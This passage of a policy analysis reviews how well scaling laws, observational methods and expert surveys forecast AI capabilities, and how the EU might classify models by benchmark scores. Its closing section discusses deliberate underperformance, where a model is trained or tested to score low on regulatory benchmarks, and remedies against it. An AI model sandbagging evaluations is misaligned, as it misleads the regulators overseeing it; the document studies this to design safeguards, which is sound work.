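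Recent work still supports this step. *InfoLaw* (2026) presents a scaling law that also accounts for the quality of the training data and how often the model sees the same text. The law was used to predict the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters, larger than any used to fit it and partly trained on new mixtures of data. The average error was 0.15% and the largest was 0.96%. For a loss of 2, the average error is 0.003, far less than the 0.12 by which a tenfold increase in compute reduced the loss in the example. These models were still small by 2026 standards, and the result doesn't show whether the law can predict the loss of a frontier model directly from much smaller ones.

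Loss is easy to predict partly because it is an average over a huge number of tokens, so luck on any one of them hardly matters. Training also reduces loss directly. And loss has no threshold for success, so it falls when a model raises the probability of the right word from 2% to 3%, even though the model would still almost never choose that word.

The main limitation is that each fit applies to only one way of training. Cai and colleagues point out that model families (groups of models that share a design, training data and procedure) differ in how much ability they gain from a given size and amount of data. A curve fitted to one company's models can therefore give wrong predictions for another's.

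### From loss to task scores

The curve from loss to a task score is usually S-shaped. Weak models score no better than guessing, stronger ones improve quickly, and the strongest level off near full marks. A common formula is

$$S = g + \frac{1-g}{1+e^{-k(x-m)}}$$

where $S$ is the score and $g$ the score from guessing, which is 0.25 on a test with four options per question. $x$ measures the model's general strength. It can be the loss with its sign reversed, or the logarithm of training compute if the forecaster skips the loss. $m$ is the strength at which the score is halfway between guessing and perfect, and $k$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

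The trouble starts on the flat part at the bottom. Take two invented four-option tests with the same steepness ($k = 3$, with $x$ as the base-10 logarithm of compute). Test A reaches its midpoint at 10^25 FLOP and test B at 10^26:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score on test A | Score on test B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 25.2% | 25.0% |
| 10^24 | 28.6% | 25.2% |
| 10^25 | 62.5% | 28.6% |
| 10^26 | 96.4% | 62.5% |

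If each test has 500 questions, a guessing model's score typically varies by about two points through luck alone. A forecaster who has only models trained with 10^23 FLOP therefore cannot tell the two tests apart, yet at 10^25 FLOP the scores differ by 34 points. Prediction is much easier once the forecaster has models whose scores are already rising with compute, because those scores show where the curve is and how steep it is.

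*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes tasks on which models already do better than guessing from tasks on which every model is still guessing. Researchers can predict later scores on the first kind with high accuracy, but at the time they had no established method for predicting when, or whether, models would improve on the second. This is awkward for policy because the dangerous abilities that a regulator most wants to foresee are the ones that no model yet has.

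A forecaster also has to choose the text on which to measure loss, and that choice can change which training data appears to produce the better model. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, both collections gave the same curve with loss measured on C4, but C4 looked much better with loss measured on computer code. On CoQA, which tests question answering in conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which collection looked better.

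### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic pointed out that developers could predict a large model's overall performance well, but not which specific abilities it would have. Later that year, Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected tasks on which performance was no better than chance for small models but rose sharply above a certain size. They called such abilities emergent, and people arguing for regulation soon adopted the word.

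Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Researchers usually see emergence under all-or-nothing scoring, where, for example, an answer to an arithmetic problem counts only if every digit is right. If they score the same models by the probability each assigns to the correct answer, the curve often rises smoothly. On this view, the models had been improving gradually, but all-or-nothing scoring didn't show it.

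The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose that a task has 20 steps, that the model must get every step right, and that its chance of success is the same at each step. Its chance of completing the task is then its accuracy per step raised to the 20th power:

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 20-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | about 0% |
| 0.90 | 12% | about 0% |
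| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.98 | 67% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% |

A modest rise in the success rate per step, from 0.90 to 0.98, lifts success on the 20-step task from 12% to 67%. Evaluators would correctly report a sudden new ability if they tested only whole tasks, and steady progress if they tested single steps.

This explanation does little to reassure a regulator. An attacker breaking into a network needs every step to work, so the victim's loss depends on whether the attacker gets in, even if accuracy at each step improved smoothly. Snell and colleagues make the general point that in many settings that matter for policy, the outcome of interest may really be all or nothing.

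Smooth progress per step also doesn't make the whole task easy to forecast. If a forecaster predicts a per-step success rate of 0.98 and the true rate is 0.97, the error is only one point per step. But it grows to 12 points on the 20-step task, where the true success rate is 54%, and on the 100-step task the forecast is nearly three times too high. Real tasks also break the assumptions behind the table. A model that checks its own work can correct mistakes and do better than the formula implies. But if a model is nearly perfect on 19 steps and can't do the 20th, it will always fail the task, however high its average success rate per step.

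The scoring explanation does not cover every case either. A 2024 follow-up led by Schaeffer found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because of the wrong answers. A model gets the point only if it gives the right option more probability than any wrong one, so a forecaster must also predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change. Snell and colleagues scored models by probability on two standard tests, MMLU (general academic knowledge) and CommonsenseQA, and still found a flat stretch followed by a rise. Lourie and colleagues cite other work in which jumps remained after the scoring was changed.

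The dispute has therefore narrowed to how often a larger model's scores on real tasks could have been predicted by extending the curve from smaller models. Few researchers would now take a sudden rise in a test score as proof of a sudden change inside the model, or claim that better scoring removes all surprises.

### How often and how far predictions hold

In July 2025, Lourie and colleagues re-examined an earlier study of 46 common language tasks and sorted the tasks by how scores changed as loss fell. On 18 of them (39%), scores improved along a regular curve that a forecaster could extend. The other 28 fell into five irregular groups: scores got worse as models improved, rose and then fell (or the reverse), were too noisy to read, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then shot up.

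The 39% figure is strict because it includes only tasks whose scores fitted a particular kind of straight line after a mathematical transformation. A task on which models score no better than chance at first and then improve rapidly counts as irregular, even though larger models do better at it. This classification is right for forecasting, because a straight line fitted to the flat part would not predict the rise.

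Whether a task scaled irregularly sometimes depended on the experimental setup. Ten of the 46 tasks also appeared in another group's study, and some scaled differently there. CommonsenseQA scores moved up and down in one study but followed a smooth curve in the other, which used differently trained models and more answer choices per question. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend, apparently because its models were too similar in loss to reveal one. A regulator who receives a smooth scaling curve from a developer would want to know whether it holds under such changes in setup.

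Five months later, researchers at Apple reported much better results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss altogether and fitted accuracy directly to training compute. They argue that forecasts in two steps add the errors of one step to those of the other. Their formula is

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

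where $Q$ is the accuracy after a correction for guessing, $C$ the training compute, and $A$ and $\alpha$ two numbers fitted separately for each test. Despite its simplicity, the formula produces an S-shape. If $\alpha$ is 0.3 and a model scores 37%, then models with ten, a hundred and a thousand times its compute should score about 61%, 78% and 88%. Models with a tenth and a hundredth of its compute should score 14% and 2%.

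The Apple team ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested the models on twelve benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, maths and programming. They then fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 percentage points. It was half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A formula with more adjustable numbers did slightly worse, with an average error of 2.5 points.

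These figures are impressive, but the team dropped every run that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because such scores were noisy and disturbed the fit. The formula therefore describes how a score continues once it has begun to rise, and leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is predicting when the rise will begin. It also assumes that unlimited compute would bring perfect accuracy. Faulty test questions can prevent this, so the team offers a variant with a lower ceiling.

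*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) examines how far ahead such forecasts reach. Most earlier studies had used multiple-choice tests, and none of the 46 tasks that Lourie and colleagues reclassified required the model to write out an answer. Schaeffer and colleagues instead gave models maths problems to solve in full, with up to 10,000 attempts at each. The researchers used Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, whose developers had published copies from many stages of training. They set aside the score of the largest model, trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and predicted it from models trained with less compute.

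On GSM8K, forecasts from compute were useful if the best model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted numbers became unstable. Forecasting the chance of solving a problem within 10,000 attempts required a model with at least about a thirtieth of the target's compute. Within these ranges, the error for one attempt or a hundred settled at around 10% of the negative logarithm of the success rate. For a true success rate of 5%, the forecast might fall between about 3.7% and 6.7%.

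A factor of a hundred is a long way in this field, though the evidence comes from one old family of models and 128 problems from each of two maths collections. The researchers also measured how much probability each model gave to a correct worked solution written in advance. The curve linking that probability to the success rate hardly changed, even when they fitted it to models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target. This stability could allow better long-range forecasts, but so far the curve's forecasts have been no more accurate than the others.

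### Predicting a rise before it starts

Snell and colleagues are the only group here to address tasks on which every available model still scores no better than chance. They fine-tune these weak models on the task. A model that fails when given only a few examples may succeed after training on thousands, so with fine-tuning, scores start to rise at weaker models. This shift is smaller when the researchers use less data. By measuring where the rise starts for several amounts of data, they can extrapolate to the handful of examples that a user would put in a prompt.

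In their formula, the rise begins at the loss

$$E(D_f) = k\,(\log D_f)^{a} + c$$

where $D_f$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, and $k$, $a$ and $c$ come from the fit. The researchers fine-tuned copies from different stages in the training of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, then put the number of examples in the prompt into the formula in place of $D_f$. They checked the method on four tests where larger models had already shown a rise. On all four, the predicted starting point was within 0.1 of the true one in units of loss, and often much closer. In some cases they could make the prediction from models with a quarter of the compute at which the rise began.

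Near the frontier, the margin of 0.1 could correspond to several times the compute, since a tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by only 0.12 in the worked example earlier. The method also needs a good set of training examples for the task. Developers have thousands of solved maths problems to train on, but very few worked examples of, say, a successful attack on a power grid, and assembling them would itself be hazardous. For tasks with plenty of safe training data, the method still gives some warning, which the usual curves do not.

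### Why the studies seem to disagree

The Apple team trained its own models with the same design and, for its main forecasts, a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues used a single model family. Lourie and colleagues used models trained on several collections of text, and the studies they compared also differed in model design and question wording. This variety probably explains much of the irregularity they found, though some tasks were irregular even when the training text and the text used for measurement stayed the same.

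Task difficulty also matters. The Apple team dropped the runs that scored near chance, so it was forecasting tests on which its models were already improving. On many of the tasks that Lourie and colleagues called irregular, scores were flat, noisy or only starting to rise across the available models. The two studies are compatible if regular curves are common on tasks that models have begun to master and rare on others.

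Models trained in different ways can still yield regular results if the forecaster predicts the upper boundary of their scores instead of each model's score. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, gathered scores for about 7,000 models and versions of models from 2022 to 2026, most of them fine-tuned by different people in different ways. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute exceed. This boundary followed an S-shaped curve as compute increased. At 10^24 FLOP, it was 83% for following instructions and 54% for hard maths problems.

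The researchers tested whether the boundary lasts by fitting it to models from one period and checking it against models from the next. On four benchmarks, covering knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share of new models under the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On maths, new models kept exceeding the boundary, because better training methods after the pretraining stage improved performance for the same compute. A regulator with a good boundary for general knowledge could therefore not assume that its boundary for maths or programming would still be right a year later.

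The researchers compared old and new models only within the range of compute that both groups covered, so these tests show how well a boundary holds up over time, not how well it extends to a larger model. Taking compute into account also helped less than one might expect. In new models, a boundary that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 percentage points on average, against 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. Within the published range, the approach still suits a regulator well because it needs only public scores and estimates of compute, and because it estimates the best performance that someone is likely to get from a model, which is a closer guide to the danger than average performance.

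### Forecasting from public scores

Outsiders rarely have a family of small models from the same developer, but they do have public test scores for models from many companies. A method called observational scaling laws uses these scores to make forecasts. It relies on a pattern reported by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues in 2024, that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, can compress a table of scores into one number per model, and that number accounts for about 80% of the differences in scores. The forecaster treats it as general ability, estimates how it grows with compute, and then fits an S-shaped curve relating it to performance on the task of interest.

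Forecasts need to account for differences between model families. Ruan and colleagues gave each family its own curve relating compute to ability. Cai and colleagues found that this requires estimating too many numbers and predicts poorly. They instead assign each family a set of hidden strengths, such as maths or reasoning, and assume that model size and training data add to these strengths in the same way for all families. Their method can give a range of uncertainty for each forecast, but it needs results from many families to work well.

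The most useful test for policy comes from Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (February 2025), researchers associated with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They compared six methods of predicting what the best models would be able to do as agents, meaning systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. Each method started with either training compute or the release date, and predicted the benchmark score directly or through one of two measures of general ability. One measure was the compressed score that Ruan and colleagues used. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

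To test the methods, the researchers sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the leading models in the next. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points:

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
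| Through compressed benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted better than compute in every method that used a measure of general ability as an intermediate step. This poses a problem for laws that rely on compute, but it is easy to explain. Release date reflects both growing compute and better ways of building models, and the forecasts covered only the leading models. It would be useless for ranking two models released on the same day. The figures also rest on few leading models and short periods, in some cases two months, so the ranking of the six forecasting methods may be partly due to chance.

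Pimpale and colleagues then used the route from date through Elo rating, which was nearly the best and needed only public data. Where they could, they made two forecasts for January 2026, a lower one that assumed a simple scaffold and a higher one that assumed the kind of careful set-up found on public leaderboards. The choice of scaffold can make a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's leading models, solved about 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one.

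| Benchmark | Simple set-up | Best public set-up | What happened by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 54% | 87% | Best score 81% |
| Cybench (computer security exercises) | 55% | 66% | Scores rose faster than surveyed forecasters expected |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; 1 is expert level) | 0.73 | No forecast | Scores rose more slowly than two prominent forecasters expected |

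The figure of 81% comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. It is the best public result, so it should be compared with the higher forecast, which was 6 points too high. That is a small error for a forecast made almost a year ahead. But the starting point was 62%, so the method predicted a gain of 25 points when the actual gain was 19, an overestimate of about a third. The outcome was consistent with the researchers' range for reaching 90%, which ran from October 2025 to September 2027.

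The Cybench forecast of 66% was probably too low. Epoch AI reports that people in a large forecasting survey underestimated progress on the benchmark, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports the same. This is only indirect evidence, because the survey is separate from the statistical forecast. If the forecast was too low, the method overestimated progress in ordinary programming and underestimated it in computer security. Of those two subjects, computer security is the one that laws on dangerous capabilities are concerned with.

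The RE-Bench forecast is hard to grade. AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, says that two of its staff, answering a survey, expected faster progress than took place. But AI Digest's page on that survey, *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), lists a best score for OpenAI's o4-mini that covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks and was read off a graph by eye. Comparing that score with the forecast of 0.73 would mean little. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach expert level around December 2026, but their 95% range was wide, from August 2025 to May 2033.

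The forecasters had warned that all their forecasts might be too low, because they had fitted them mostly to models that predate reasoning models. The forecast did prove too low for Cybench, but not for SWE-bench Verified. A change in training methods can thus make a forecast wrong without it being clear in advance whether the forecast will be too high or too low.

### Forecasts by people

Statistical curves use only past scores, while people can also consider new training methods, investment and what companies are likely to try next. The largest regular exercise of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public.

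In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to predict the longest time horizon any AI model would have by the end of the year. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best model when the survey opened could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median prediction for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

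On 8 May METR, the organisation that measures these time horizons, added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its results, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In under three weeks, the record had passed the public's median for the whole year and come within half an hour of the other two medians. The survey remained open until 11 May, so a few respondents may have known the result. The jump was so fast partly because the record changes only when METR tests a strong new model and publishes the result. Even so, forecasters who expected the figure to slightly more than double in eight months saw it double within those three weeks.

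An earlier round gave a similar result. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a late-2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems in the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. It had found the same in a study of earlier forecasts on three other benchmarks, including the maths test MATH and the knowledge test MMLU.

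According to a comment on the institute's post, the programming test had only 15 problems. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems, while GPT-5.2 solved five. Going from one to five is real progress, but on a test this small, two or three lucky solutions can make a forecast look wrong by four years.

Other forecasts have been too high. In the survey for 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, one point above the forecast from Pimpale and colleagues and 7 points above the actual score. AI 2027, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85% on the same benchmark by the middle of that year. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts the best actual score at 74.5%. The AI blog Planned Obsolescence reports that its writer's forecasts for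 2025 were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and far too low for AI companies' revenue.

The difference may come partly from who answers. People who choose to take a survey about AI progress probably follow the field closely and expect fast change, whereas the institute recruits a broader panel. Some of the difference also comes from the benchmarks. Forecasters predicted too much progress on a programming test that many companies were already working to improve on, and too little on newer or less popular benchmarks. Given this record, a regulator cannot correct expert forecasts by adding a fixed amount.

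According to Epoch AI, one reason for the miss on Cybench was that many forecasters expected companies to hesitate to publish high scores on a security benchmark, because these might attract scrutiny. The companies published them anyway. Forecasting public scores therefore includes predicting what companies will disclose, which could change if high scores began to carry legal duties.

### What a regulator could rely on

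Forecasts are most dependable for averages over many tasks, because irregularities on single tasks cancel out. According to Pimpale and colleagues, David Owen of Epoch AI found in 2024 that compute predicted the average score on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests, but not the scores on individual tests. Krajewski and colleagues report that OpenAI, in 2023, predicted GPT-4's average success on a set of programming problems from models with a thousandth of the compute, although success on single problems sometimes fell as models grew. A regulator could therefore place some trust in a forecast of a model's average score across a hundred security exercises, but much less in a forecast of whether it will be able to break into one particular kind of system.

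It also matters how far ahead a prediction reaches. Heim and Koessler reported that the largest training runs grow fourfold each year. At that rate, the Apple team's factor of 6.7 corresponds to about 16 months of progress at the frontier, and the factor of four that Snell and colleagues achieved corresponds to one year. The hundredfold range on Pythia would amount to more than three years, but it would be rash to count on that for other model families and tasks. Predictions this far ahead are enough for a check before the next training run, but not for a law meant to last a decade.

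Good forecasts also need models from one family, which usually only the developer has. The developer can train small versions with the same data and methods as the planned model, while an outsider has to combine scores from models that differ in unpublished ways. A regulator that wanted the developer's better forecast would have to request it, along with the small-model results behind it, before the planned model's training starts. The regulator could then compare the forecast with the finished model's scores to judge how far to trust that developer's next forecast.

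A forecast based on small models should state which tasks those models could not do at all. If every small model scores zero on a task, the next model might succeed at it, or the next five might all fail. A developer that reports "no sign of the ability" in its small models has therefore not yet given a reason to expect that the large one will lack it.

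## Sorting models by measured capability

Once a developer has trained a model, a regulator can test it instead of inferring its abilities from compute or smaller models. Two designs from 2025 and 2026 would sort models by test results. Outside experts working for the European Commission's science service proposed a public score for general capability, calculated from ordinary benchmarks. In the United States, President Trump ordered a classified test of models' ability to attack or defend computer systems.

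### A capability score for the EU

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, models trained with more than a set amount of compute are presumed to have high-impact capabilities. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest measuring the capabilities directly. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre as external experts, and it does not represent Commission policy. They leave open whether their method would be a suitable legal tool for deciding which models pose systemic risk. Article 51, as consolidated in July 2026, still bases the presumption on training compute.

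The method starts with a table of test scores for many models. The worked example has 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge, with ten answer options per question), GPQA Diamond (science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour), the hardest level of MATH (maths problems), and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The researchers standardise the scores on each benchmark by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread, so a lead of one percentage point counts for more on a benchmark where most models score about the same.

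They next apply principal component analysis, the technique behind observational scaling laws, to find the weighted combination of standardised scores along which the models differ most. This first principal component serves as the measure of general capability:

$$S = \sum_i p_i\,\frac{x_i - m_i}{s_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's score on benchmark $i$, $m_i$ and $s_i$ are the average and the spread on that benchmark, and $p_i$ is the weight that the analysis gives it. The last three are fixed once the table is complete, so the formula reduces to a sum that any developer can work out:

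$$S = 2.60 \times \text{MMLU-Pro} + 3.27 \times \text{GPQA} + 2.30 \times \text{MATH} + 1.98 \times \text{HumanEval} - 5.25$$

Each test score goes in as a fraction, so 73.5% becomes 0.735. A result of zero corresponds to the average model in the table.

A model counts as having high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as high as a reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice of reference to the authority, because it depends on law, policy and how much risk is acceptable. For their example they used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They call this choice arbitrary and considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic by July 2025. For GPT-4o, the sum is

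$$1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 - 5.25 = 0.98$$

The study gives 0.99 because it uses unrounded weights. The same calculation gives 0.51 for Llama 3.1 405B and 1.81 for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The study reports 0.52 and 1.83.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula puts its training compute at

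$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MATH | HumanEval | Capability score | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (reference) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 | Not published |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

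The EU compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers Llama but not DeepSeek-V3, which is the stronger model even though it took less than a tenth of the compute to train. About 85% of DeepSeek's lead comes from the science and maths questions, and the two models are only three points apart on general knowledge.

The seriousness of the mistake depends on which model the authority uses as the reference. If it chose OpenAI's o1-preview, which scores 2.79, neither model would have high-impact capabilities, and the compute threshold would have produced a false alarm but no miss. The ranking of the two models would stay the same.

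The score could supplement compute but not replace it, because a regulator can calculate the score only after a model is trained. The Commission could use it as evidence for designating a model below the compute threshold, and developers could use it as evidence to contest the presumption that applies above the threshold.

### Testing in tiers

To avoid wasting money on running every benchmark on every model, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing in three steps, with pass marks they describe as illustrative. The first step excludes models that score below 65% on MMLU-Pro. The second tests the rest on GPQA Diamond and MATH, with pass marks of 40% and 45%. Only models that pass both steps are tested on the remaining benchmarks and given an overall score.

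In the example, 19 of the 33 models would leave after the first test. None of the nine models that score at least as high as GPT-4o overall would leave early. The study does not specify whether a model leaves at the second step when it misses one mark or only when it misses both. Llama 3.1 405B misses the GPQA mark by four points and passes the MATH mark by 0.2, so whether it would leave depends on which rule applies.

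The last step would also test models as agents. The researchers suggest 50 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified and a short version of MLE-bench, which tests machine learning engineering. These tests come last because they are the most expensive. The worked example omits both, so its scores don't measure how well a model can carry out a long task with tools.

Early exit can go wrong when a test is faulty. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek's V3, scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro and came third from last overall. It repeatedly ran out of tokens before answering, and the researchers acknowledge that their set-up for this model was broken. An authority that accepted the score would have dismissed one of the strongest models of early 2025 after a single test.

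### How stable the score is

Hobbhahn and colleagues checked how much the ranking changes when the inputs change. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, a statistic that is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. When they added random errors of typically 5 percentage points to the test scores, tau was 0.91, which means about 23 of the 528 pairs of models changed order. With errors of 10 points, agreement was clearly weaker, though the study gives two different values for tau, 0.72 and 0.82.

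The choice of benchmarks mattered somewhat more than the choice of models. Dropping one benchmark gave a tau of 0.91 to 0.93, and dropping two gave 0.80 to 0.88. Dropping 20 of the 33 models at random gave 0.98. The researchers conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, although they call the tests preliminary.

A ranking can be stable overall but unreliable near the threshold, where small differences have legal consequences. The French model Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o's 0.99. Four more correct answers among the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond would have closed the gap. The proposal requires the average of three runs on that benchmark, which reduces the effect of chance but cannot remove it. An authority that used the score would need to request further tests for models within some margin of the threshold.

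The score also discards information. The first principal component accounts for 69% of the differences between models in the example, compared with about 80% in earlier work by Ruan and colleagues. The second accounts for 18%, so two models with the same score can have quite different strengths. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully established what the first component means, and that the pattern may shift as new models and benchmarks appear.

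Some of the data are plainly wrong. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed as scoring 73% on the hardest maths problems, the same as o1-preview, and 8% on MMLU-Pro, which is less than guessing would give. The researchers estimated a few missing scores statistically, which may explain the 73%. They present the example as a proof of concept and say a real version would have to be much more rigorous.

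The complicated weighting may not be necessary. After standardisation, the four benchmarks have nearly equal weight, from 23% to 26%. A plain average ranks the three models in the table in the same order, with 59% for Llama, 64% for GPT-4o and 72% for DeepSeek-V3. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer such an average as an alternative that loses little accuracy. It would be easier to explain in court, and a model's score would not change when the authority added other models to the table.

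### Models presumed safe by comparison

An authority can also use such a comparison in reverse and exempt any model weaker than one already known to be safe. Anderljung and colleagues raised this exemption, among others, in 2023. Its advantage is that an authority with one strong model that has proved harmless can apply it without knowing at what capability level models become dangerous.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, applies the idea to one risk at a time. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions. The new model must not score higher than the reference by more than a negligible margin on any relevant quick benchmark. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The developer must also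 not know of any difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would increase the risk. A model that qualifies needs less scrutiny, and the developer does not have to bring in outside evaluators for that risk.

The Code compares every benchmark separately, which is safer than comparing averages. If GPT-4o were the safe reference, an exemption based on overall score would cover the 24 models in the Joint Research Centre example that score lower, including seven that beat GPT-4o on at least one benchmark. One of the seven, GPT-4o mini, solved 52% of the hard maths problems, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. But even the Code's comparison covers only the abilities that someone chose to test. If a developer trained a modest model on virology papers, the effect might not show in its maths or programming scores.

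Poor elicitation is another danger because it can make a strong model score too low. A regulator looking for strong models would then miss it and give it a reassuring label. DeepSeek-R1 scored so badly in the example that it would have been classed as weaker than almost any reference model.

The reference model may also be less safe than it seems. The Code accepts a model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, provided the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A lack of known harm is weaker evidence than a thorough test. The reference's good record may also depend on how it is deployed. For example, if it runs only on the developer's servers, the company can block suspicious users, but a slightly weaker model with open weights would lack that protection. If users later discover a dangerous ability in the reference, every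 exemption that relied on it loses its basis.

### How benchmarks wear out

A capability score is only as reliable as its benchmarks, which become less reliable over time. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months.

The most predictable problem is saturation. A model with full marks on all four benchmarks would score 4.90, and OpenAI's o3-mini had already reached 3.11 in early 2025. Once several models get nearly everything right, the formula can no longer tell them apart, even if they differ widely on harder work. This would matter little with a low threshold, but the AI Act's definition requires the reference to keep up with the most advanced models, so the threshold rises towards the level at which the benchmarks no longer distinguish between models. Older models would also stop qualifying as the threshold rose,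 as they would with a rising compute threshold. Replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview as the reference would reduce the number of qualifying models from nine to two, out of 33.

The study counts a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of the maximum. HumanEval did not qualify, since its top three models scored 97%, 95% and 94%, but the researchers suspected that it no longer meaningfully separated frontier models. Errors in a benchmark's answer key can keep every model a few points short of full marks indefinitely, so the researchers would let the regulator set a lower maximum for such a benchmark.

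Contamination occurs when test questions and their answers get into a model's training data, so the model can score well from memory. A contaminated model may set off a false alarm because it looks stronger than it is. Contamination of the reference model raises the score that other models have to reach, so some models that are stronger than the reference will appear weaker and escape scrutiny.

Faulty tasks also distort scores. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks that Hobbhahn and colleagues had chosen for the last step. OpenAI examined 138 of its 500 problems, mostly ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or a sixth of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark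 no longer measured coding ability well. Epoch AI rated the benchmark as flawed in September.

The two faults make each other worse. If a test accepts only one repair, a model that has memorized the published repair will pass, while a model that programs better but writes a different correct repair will fail. On the proposed subset of 50 problems, each such mistake would change the score by two percentage points. OpenAI could find these faults only because the problems and tests were public, but this also allowed them to end up in models' training data.

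### Deliberate underperformance

Companies normally want high benchmark scores, but they have a reason to want lower ones if a high score brings legal duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues distinguish two ways a developer could lower a model's score. It could train the model to do badly on the chosen benchmarks, or it could leave the model unchanged and test it badly, for instance by giving it poor tools.

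Their first remedy is exact test instructions. For the question-and-answer benchmarks, these specify how the tester words the prompt, how much randomness the model uses and how often to repeat the test, which leaves little room for manipulation. For agent tests, they suggest a minimum set of tools, including one for editing code, but expect underperformance to be easier to hide there. They would forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to detect it. The authority could also keep some questions hidden. If it got a much better result than the developer did, using the method the developer claimed to have used, the authority's result would count.

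They also expect reputation to discourage cheating, since customers read a low score as a sign of a poor product. This is plausible for a company that sells access to its model and competes on those benchmarks, but less so for one that can advertise other results or mainly uses the model internally.

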